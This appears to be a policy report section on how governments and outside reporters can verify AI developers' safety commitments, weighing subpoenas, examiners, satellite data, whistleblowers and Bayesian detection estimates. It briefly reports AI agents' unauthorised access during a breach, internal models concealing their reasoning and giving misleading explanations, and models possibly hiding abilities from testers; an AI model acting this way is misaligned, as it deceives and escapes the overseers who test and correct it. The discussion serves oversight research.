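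### What a power to demand documents adds

An official with subpoena power can decide what to request from a company, while an invited evaluator sees only what the company agrees to show. In August 2026 the Alabama Attorney General (2026) sent OpenAI a subpoena about the breach and defined the subject to include any other unauthorised access by OpenAI's models or agents during July. This wording covers incidents that Alabama had never heard of, so it can produce a more complete account than a question about a known event.

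A subpoena also makes a dishonest answer riskier, because a company that lies to investigators or destroys records can face penalties. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require a developer that redacts a published safety document to keep the unredacted text for five years. An official who later obtained the original could check whether the company had removed a trade secret or something merely embarrassing. An outsider would need Anthropic's permission to do the same for the redactions in METR's autumn assessment of the company.

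But subpoenas are slow. Alabama's attorney general announced his subpoena on 24 August, about six weeks after the breach, in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California sued four months after the breach, apparently still without the full list of incidents. A judge can order OpenAI to produce more information, but the company can contest each request, and a trial could be years away. The Facebook case took sixteen months to go from the newspaper reports of March 2018 to the settlement with the FTC.

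Cooperation produced more documents in this case, and sooner. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research had well over a thousand internal transcripts within weeks of agreeing terms with OpenAI. The California attorney general's office said it had a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI gave the investigators more partly because they had agreed not to ask about certain subjects, and the state was asking about exactly those subjects.

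Investigators also have little reason to publish good news. An attorney general who reads a company's records and finds nothing wrong will usually close the investigation without publishing anything, so the public hears about alleged violations but almost never about commitments the company kept. A yearly report backed by a legal power to demand documents would cover both. It also wouldn't have to wait for a court. If a developer hadn't answered by the publication date, the reporting office could state what it had requested and when, as the IAEA does with Iran, and ask again the next year.

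### The Carnegie report on "trust but verify"

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace with Scott Singer as lead writer, is about how to put laws like SB 53 into practice. Singer and his co-authors write that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they regulate too early, but that serious harm may come first if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence in the meantime. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies verify their claims.

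The report, published on 10 November, advises California to settle some practical questions early, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incoming information about incidents. These choices will largely determine what the office can learn. If a framework contains only general aims, officials have nothing to compare the company's conduct with. The report also argues that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

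The Carnegie paper's description of SB 53 is a little generous. California's law relies heavily on trust, and its provisions for verification are mostly a duty to review incident reports and the possibility of a lawsuit. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the approach as structured transparency that builds evidence for later regulation, which seems closer to what the legislature passed. The Carnegie paper also treats SB 53 as a first step, so the two mostly disagree about how large a step it was.

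### Government examiners

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that federal examiners test models and inspect safety practices at every developer that has trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The examiners would have a standing presence at these developers, like the Federal Reserve teams that supervise the largest American banks.

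Under ARI's proposal, examiners would check whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework meets minimum federal standards. Accredited private firms could eventually help check compliance, but the government would always judge whether frameworks are adequate, because deciding how much safety is enough is a matter of public policy. Minimum standards would stop a developer from passing with a framework that promised little.

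The plan for private firms resembles the system that worked in Gujarat. Fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and no firm could earn more than a set share of its revenue from any one developer. In the final phase, two firms would examine each area of risk, one chosen by the developer and the other assigned by the government. A marked difference between their results would lead to a review, so a lenient firm would risk being caught. Passing an examination would not protect a developer from lawsuits, unlike certification under SB 813 as introduced.

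Developers would also file confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated their own research, and report any major change within four business days. The government would publish a yearly aggregate of these reports. ARI's case for confidentiality is strong here, since the figures would be valuable to competitors. But if four developers review nearly all of their agents' work and a fifth reviews almost none, the aggregate would show a tolerable average without revealing which company the public should worry about.

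ARI would make some company-level information public, including every framework and summaries about safety, evaluation and oversight. It could also publish the result of each compliance examination, commitment by commitment, without the evidence. This would take little extra work because the examiners would already have made those findings, and stating that a company had tested every model on time would not reveal a trade secret.

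### The case against such offices

Funding is probably the weakest objection to such an office. New York makes large developers pay the full cost of its office in proportional shares, so the office depends on the industry for its budget. But a developer that dislikes a finding can't withhold its share.

Expertise is a harder problem. Officials who have spent their careers on floods or insurance will struggle to judge whether a test brought out a model's full capabilities, and AI companies can outbid a state for people who can. Since working on the Carnegie report, one member of its writing group has moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI, although another writer has joined California's Office of Emergency Services. ARI proposes special hiring and pay rules. It expects that the government could maintain deep expertise but probably couldn't continuously examine every developer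 in every area of risk. An office could start by comparing test dates with launch dates, which requires much less expertise.

Filings can also leak. Criminals and foreign governments would be interested in a summary of how a model might evade its controls, and each additional office that holds a copy is another place it could be stolen from. California and New York exempt the filings from public records requests and limit which staff can see them. The risk of leaks also helps explain why the yearly reports are anonymous, though anonymity protects companies poorly when only a handful have models large enough for the law to cover. An office that worries about readers identifying a company may remove so much detail that they learn nothing from the report.

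New York's office must consider passing incident reports and risk summaries to the attorney general. A developer that knows prosecutors may read its filings has a reason to write them cautiously. ARI proposes that no developer should face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone, which seems sensible, provided the disclosure doesn't excuse the conduct it reveals.

Lawyers disagree about whether the state rules conflict. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork of laws, while Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three states' laws substantially harmonised and, in effect, a national standard. The second view looks more accurate for now. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours will normally meet California's deadline too, and it can publish one framework for both states. The burden is mostly duplicated work, though it would grow if a dozen more states each required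 their own audit.

The Trump administration opposes state laws of this kind. Government Technology reported that states could lose broadband funding under an executive order if they did not comply with its limits on AI regulation. Congress could also override the state laws, and members are debating a bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models. California and New York have partly prepared for a federal system. Both let their offices accept incident reports made under an equivalent or stricter federal rule, and New York requires developers that report this way to send its office a copy.

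## What a finding of compliance is worth at each level of access

A state official who has read a developer's internal files and an academic who has read only its website could both write "no violation found" about the same promise. That finding is good evidence of compliance only if the reviewer would probably have discovered a violation had there been one.

If Bown had found that China met its Phase One purchase targets, readers could have believed him, because two customs services recorded the same cargoes. PwC's favourable opinion of Facebook's privacy programme supported a much narrower conclusion, that the controls Facebook had described were working. In most countries, a clean result from nuclear inspectors covers only declared material. Governments' CFC-11 figures indicated compliance for years while somebody was making the gas.

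Readers sometimes can't interpret a clean report because they don't know what the reporter checked, as with the State Department's silence in April 2025 about the alleged Chinese nuclear test. California's yearly AI incident report doesn't have to cover whether developers followed their frameworks, so a report without complaints won't be evidence that they did.

Brundage and colleagues avoid some of this confusion by listing what an auditor could miss at each of their four assurance levels. A level 1 auditor typically has a few weeks and could miss undisclosed models, differences between a company's paperwork and its practice, and deliberate concealment. A level 2 auditor has months and can catch sloppy work or a favourable selection of test results, but could still miss a secret training run. Detecting most large secret runs takes level 3, which Brundage and colleagues thought in January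 2026 might be ready by early 2027 if serious investment began soon. They estimate, very loosely, that level 1 costs $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

### Five commitments at four levels of access

In the table, "can confirm" means that a reporter could justify either "met" or "not met". "Can only refute" means that the reporter might find proof of a breach, but finding none would not show compliance. The ratings assume that any documents are genuine and that the commitment is worded clearly enough to judge.

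| Commitment | Public record | Reporter's own measurements | Documents the developer supplies | Direct access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Can confirm | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Test before release | Can only refute | Undetermined | Can confirm for the models listed | Can confirm, if the reporter can also search for unlisted models |
| Secure model weights | Can only refute | Undetermined | Can confirm that the controls exist on paper | Can confirm that particular controls work, but not that nobody has stolen the weights |
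| Limit internal use | Undetermined, unless somebody leaks | Undetermined | Can only refute | Can confirm for the systems examined |
| Pause at a threshold | Can only refute | Can only refute | Can only refute | Can confirm that work stopped; may not settle whether the model crossed the threshold |

Even an inspector with direct access can miss security problems, such as a past theft. The inspector can try to copy a model's weights and see whether an alarm goes off, but a skilled thief may have left no sign. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers, and there are probably other cases that aren't public.

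To check a promise to pause, a reporter has to establish whether the model crossed the threshold and whether the company carried on regardless. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, explain why crossing the threshold is easier to prove than to rule out. If an outside tester gets a model to write a working cyberattack, the model has that ability. If the tester fails, the model may lack the ability, it may be hiding it, or the tester may not have tried the right approach. The test record can be the same whether the model lacks the ability or is hiding it.

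Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for more modest claims, such as those about bias. They object to treating those tests as proof that a model has no hidden objectives or catastrophic abilities. They judge that independent verifiers currently lack the access to check the claims that California's SB 53 relies on, but can partly check those under the EU's AI Act.

Publishing a framework is the easiest of the five promises to confirm, but also the least important. The 1963 test-ban treaty had a similar weakness. According to War on the Rocks, it did not ban underground nuclear tests, which would have required intrusive inspections, so the countries that signed it could keep testing underground.

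### Evidence that AI development leaves outside the company

Reporters without direct access have to rely on whatever is available outside the company. Released models are the most convenient source because anyone can test them, and a second team can repeat the tests. But Brundage and colleagues point out that a company also runs other versions, including research models, previews for partners and internal tools with broader permissions. It can also change the filters around a released model at any time, so a finding may be out of date within days or weeks.

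Large computing sites are hard to hide. *Methodology*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation as features that help analysts recognise a data centre from above. The group's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 large American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By September 2026, according to its *AI data centers*, the group was tracking 86 sites with an estimated 44%. Coverage had grown quickly, but the group was not yet tracking more than half of the world's capacity.

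Aerial and satellite photographs can expose a false statement about a site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that xAI received permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis. In spring 2025, aerial photographs showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image that October showed 12. In the United Arab Emirates, the builder Khazna announced in April 2025 that a data centre's steel structures were complete, but a picture from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. The company might have meant something else by "steel structures", so even with photographs, part of the dispute is about wording.

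These methods reveal much less about what happens inside the building. A data centre looks the same from above whether its chips are training a model or serving customers, so an overhead image could not show whether a developer had kept a promise to stop training a dangerous model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it is difficult to tell from power consumption how chips are being used when the operator is trying to cheat. A determined developer could also spread a training run across many smaller sites. For these reasons they prefer tracking chips from the factory onwards to searching for secret data centres. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests using customs data to follow the components and infrared images to find concealed sites by their heat.

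*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) suggests that governments could probably verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years. But they would first have to install verification hardware inside the buildings, which amounts to direct access.

Incidents can provide better evidence of conduct because the victim, like Hugging Face in July 2026, keeps its own records and has little reason to protect the developer. But reporters learn of an incident only if someone outside the developer notices it and is willing to disclose it. A year without reported incidents could mean that a developer's safeguards worked, or that its agents misbehaved only on its own computers. An incident also doesn't show which promise, if any, the developer broke, since a developer may do all the monitoring it promised and still miss an attack.

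### What insiders can add

Outsiders' best source on a developer's internal use of its models is often an employee who talks. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, relied on more than two dozen sources. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, some internal models had concealed how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations, and testers sometimes could not control them. OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

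The accounts, as IBTimes UK summarises them, could help a compliance reporter decide what to ask, but they aren't enough for a finding because they don't tie a particular model and date to a particular commitment. More than two dozen sources are much better than one, though several may have been describing the same tests.

Former employees who speak openly often warn about overall risk rather than about broken commitments. The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told New York City lawmakers that AI companies were being "extremely reckless". He may be right, but a company can be reckless and still keep all its promises.

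David Robinson could be more useful to a compliance reporter. He helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw safety reports for 12 launches before resigning, according to Financial Express' *‘Not nearly careful enough’*. In the passages it quotes, he criticises OpenAI's culture but does not allege that the company broke a particular commitment. But because he helped write the framework, he might know whether the safeguards disputed in the case of GPT-5.3-Codex were meant to depend on long-range autonomy.

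Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for a wide range of claims, including claims about how a company develops its models. Several proposals for international agreements also rely on them, in part because other methods are weak against secret projects. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends secure and anonymous channels for reporting such projects, but employees still have to feel safe using these channels. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that OpenAI's recent dismissals expose the risks of self-policing. If employees are afraid of losing their jobs, the absence of complaints is very weak evidence that a company is keeping its promises.

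### How far to trust a clean report or an accusation

A simple calculation shows how much the chance of detection matters. All the inputs are illustrative, because nobody knows how many developers are breaking a given promise or how often a reporter would notice.

Suppose 20 of 100 developers are breaking a promise, and a reporter with little access has a 0.3 chance of detecting each breach and never makes a false accusation. On average, the reporter catches 6 of the 20 and misses 14. The 80 compliant developers also get clean reports, so 14 of the 94 clean reports are about developers in breach. A clean report therefore lowers a reader's estimate of the chance of a breach only slightly, from 20% to 14.9%.

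With a detection probability of 0.9, the reporter would miss only 2 of the 20, so 2 of the 82 clean reports (2.4%) would be wrong.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same results. Let p be the share of developers in breach, D the detection probability and F the chance of a false alarm about a compliant developer. A developer in breach gets a clean report with probability 1 − D, and a compliant one with probability 1 − F. The share of clean reports that are about developers in breach is therefore

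p(1 − D) / [p(1 − D) + (1 − p)(1 − F)]

If D and F are both zero, this equals p, and the reader learns nothing from the clean report. The result also depends on p. A reader who thinks half of all developers are in breach should still put the chance that a developer is in breach at 41% after a clean report, if the detection probability is 0.3 and there are no false alarms. Real reporters can miss a larger share of breaches than that. In Gujarat, auditors paid by the plants reported 7% of them over the soot limit when 59% were, so even if every report of a breach was right, about 56% of the plants with clean reports were over the limit.

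The corresponding formula for accusations, the share that are correct, is

pD / [pD + (1 − p)F]

Suppose 5% of developers are in breach, the detection probability is 0.6 and the false alarm rate is 0.1. Among 1,000 developers, the reporter correctly accuses 30 of the 50 in breach and wrongly accuses 95 of the other 950. Only 30 of the 125 accusations, or 24%, are right, because compliant developers far outnumber those in breach.

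If more access raised the reporter's detection rate from 0.6 to 0.9, 32% of the accusations would be right. If fewer mistakes cut the false alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.02, 61% would be right. The larger gain from cutting false alarms is a strong argument for letting developers reply before publication, and for writing "not determinable" when a commitment has two reasonable readings. Some real breaches would also be marked "not determinable", so a cautious reporter would detect fewer breaches.

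The same problem affects technical tools. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which researchers read a model's internal activity to detect deceptive answers. The method caught 95 to 99% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of honest answers. If one answer in a thousand were deceptive, about 91% of the flagged answers would be honest. Such a tool would help an inspector choose which answers to examine, but a flag alone wouldn't justify a finding.

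### What repetition adds

A recurring report gives the reporter several chances to catch a breach that lasts, such as a missing insider-threat programme. If each report has a detection probability of D and the reports are independent, the chance that all n of them miss it is (1 − D)^n. The chance that at least one catches it is

1 − (1 − D)^n

If each report has a 30% chance of detecting a lasting breach, five reports have an 83% chance (1 − 0.7^5) of detecting it. A reader who initially put the chance of a breach at 20% could reasonably lower it to 4% after five clean reports.

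But independence is a generous assumption. Suppose that half of all breaches are invisible at the reporter's level of access, and that the reporter catches the others with a probability of 0.6. A single report still catches 30% of all breaches, as before. Five reports catch only

0.5 × (1 − 0.4^5) = 49.5%

A hundred more reports could not push this above 50%. After five clean reports, the reader's 20% would have fallen only to about 11%. The reader could not tell from those reports which of the two situations applied.

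A weak source that reveals different breaches can therefore be worth more than another report from a good one. Suppose employees also reveal 20% of the remaining breaches each year, including those the reporter can't see. Over five years, the two sources together would reveal 83% of breaches. Krawec attributes much of the IAEA's success to a similar practice of comparing information from different sources. The gain depends on the sources missing different breaches, and a developer that misled its reporter and frightened its employees would weaken both sources.

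Repeated reporting also makes a false accusation more likely. With a false alarm rate of 0.1, a compliant developer has a 41% chance of at least one false accusation in five independent reports. A second accusation is informative if it rests on separate evidence. In the example where 24% of accusations were right, a developer accused in two independent reports would be in breach about 65% of the time. If the reporter misreads the same ambiguous sentence every year, the later accusations add no information.

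Later reports may miss a breach that happens only once. For example, if a developer skips the tests for one model, next year's reporter may examine only newer models.

### When a report deters a breach

A report can also change conduct before anyone is caught. Suppose a developer would gain G by breaking a promise and lose L if a reporter found out. The expected loss is D × L, so a developer that cares only about money will keep the promise if

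D × L > G

Suppose a developer would gain $30 million by skipping a month of tests and launching before a competitor. To deter this, the expected loss from being caught has to exceed the gain, so the loss itself must be more than $100 million if the probability of detection is 0.3, but only more than about $33 million if it is 0.9. More access can therefore partly substitute for a larger penalty by making detection more likely.

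With a detection probability of 0.3, California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would deter only breaches worth less than $300,000 to the company. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, or €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. At the same detection probability, that would deter breaches worth up to €180 million. Besides the fine, a company might also lose customers or face lawsuits.

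D also has to include the chance that somebody acts on the finding. If reporters detect 90% of breaches but officials pursue only a third of those they find, the effective probability is 0.3. The long American delay over China's Phase One shortfall would have lowered D in this sense. False alarms weaken deterrence too. If a compliant developer suffers the same loss with probability F, breaking the promise adds only D − F to its risk, and the condition becomes

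(D − F) × L > G

A developer can also choose how to cheat. If it knows that half of all possible breaches are invisible to the reporter, it will prefer one of those, and the average detection probability no longer matters. A reporter could pick models at random from the developer's list, as nuclear inspectors pick containers, but this would still miss a breach involving a model left off the list.

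Insiders make that choice riskier for the developer, which can't be sure who will talk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) predicts that the possibility of whistleblowing will discourage violations for this reason, and adds that people involved in a secret project may have their own concerns about it.

The condition is a simplification, since many people at AI companies care about safety and would keep a promise that costs them money. But the temptation to break one can be large. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a model whose safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe for a particular use, covers only AI research. The developer would have to give up lucrative work in other areas, even if it privately thought that work was safe.

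### The value of an inconclusive report

A reporter with little access arguably does more harm than good, because people who read a finding of compliance may stop asking questions. This might have happened after inspectors found Iraq's reactor fuel in place in November 1990. The danger is greatest when the reporter publishes only a grade or a general opinion, and smaller if readers also learn which breaches the reporter had almost no chance of detecting.

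Even an inconclusive report can record how a developer interpreted a promise at the time. If the developer changes its interpretation after something goes wrong, an earlier edition can show that it previously read the promise differently. The White House Accord offers an early opportunity to start such a record, since CNA reported a deadline of 31 December 2026 for hiring auditors. A reporter could ask each company on 1 January for the auditor's name and the date of the contract, and publish the answers.

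A refusal to give access can also be informative. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference (count it against the company) when a company refuses access without adequate justification. How much a refusal should count depends on how often compliant companies refuse. Suppose again that 20% of developers are in breach, that half of those refuse to show their test logs, and that a fifth of compliant developers refuse too. Of 100 developers, 10 in breach and 16 compliant ones refuse, so a refusal raises the chance of a breach from 20% to 38%. That justifies asking harder questions but falls well short of supporting a finding of "not met".

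Refusal is stronger evidence of noncompliance if compliant developers have less reason to refuse. A reporter could offer to read the logs at the developer's office and publish only whether each test took place before launch. If four developers accepted those terms and a fifth still refused, citing trade secrets, readers could ask what it needed to protect that its competitors did not.
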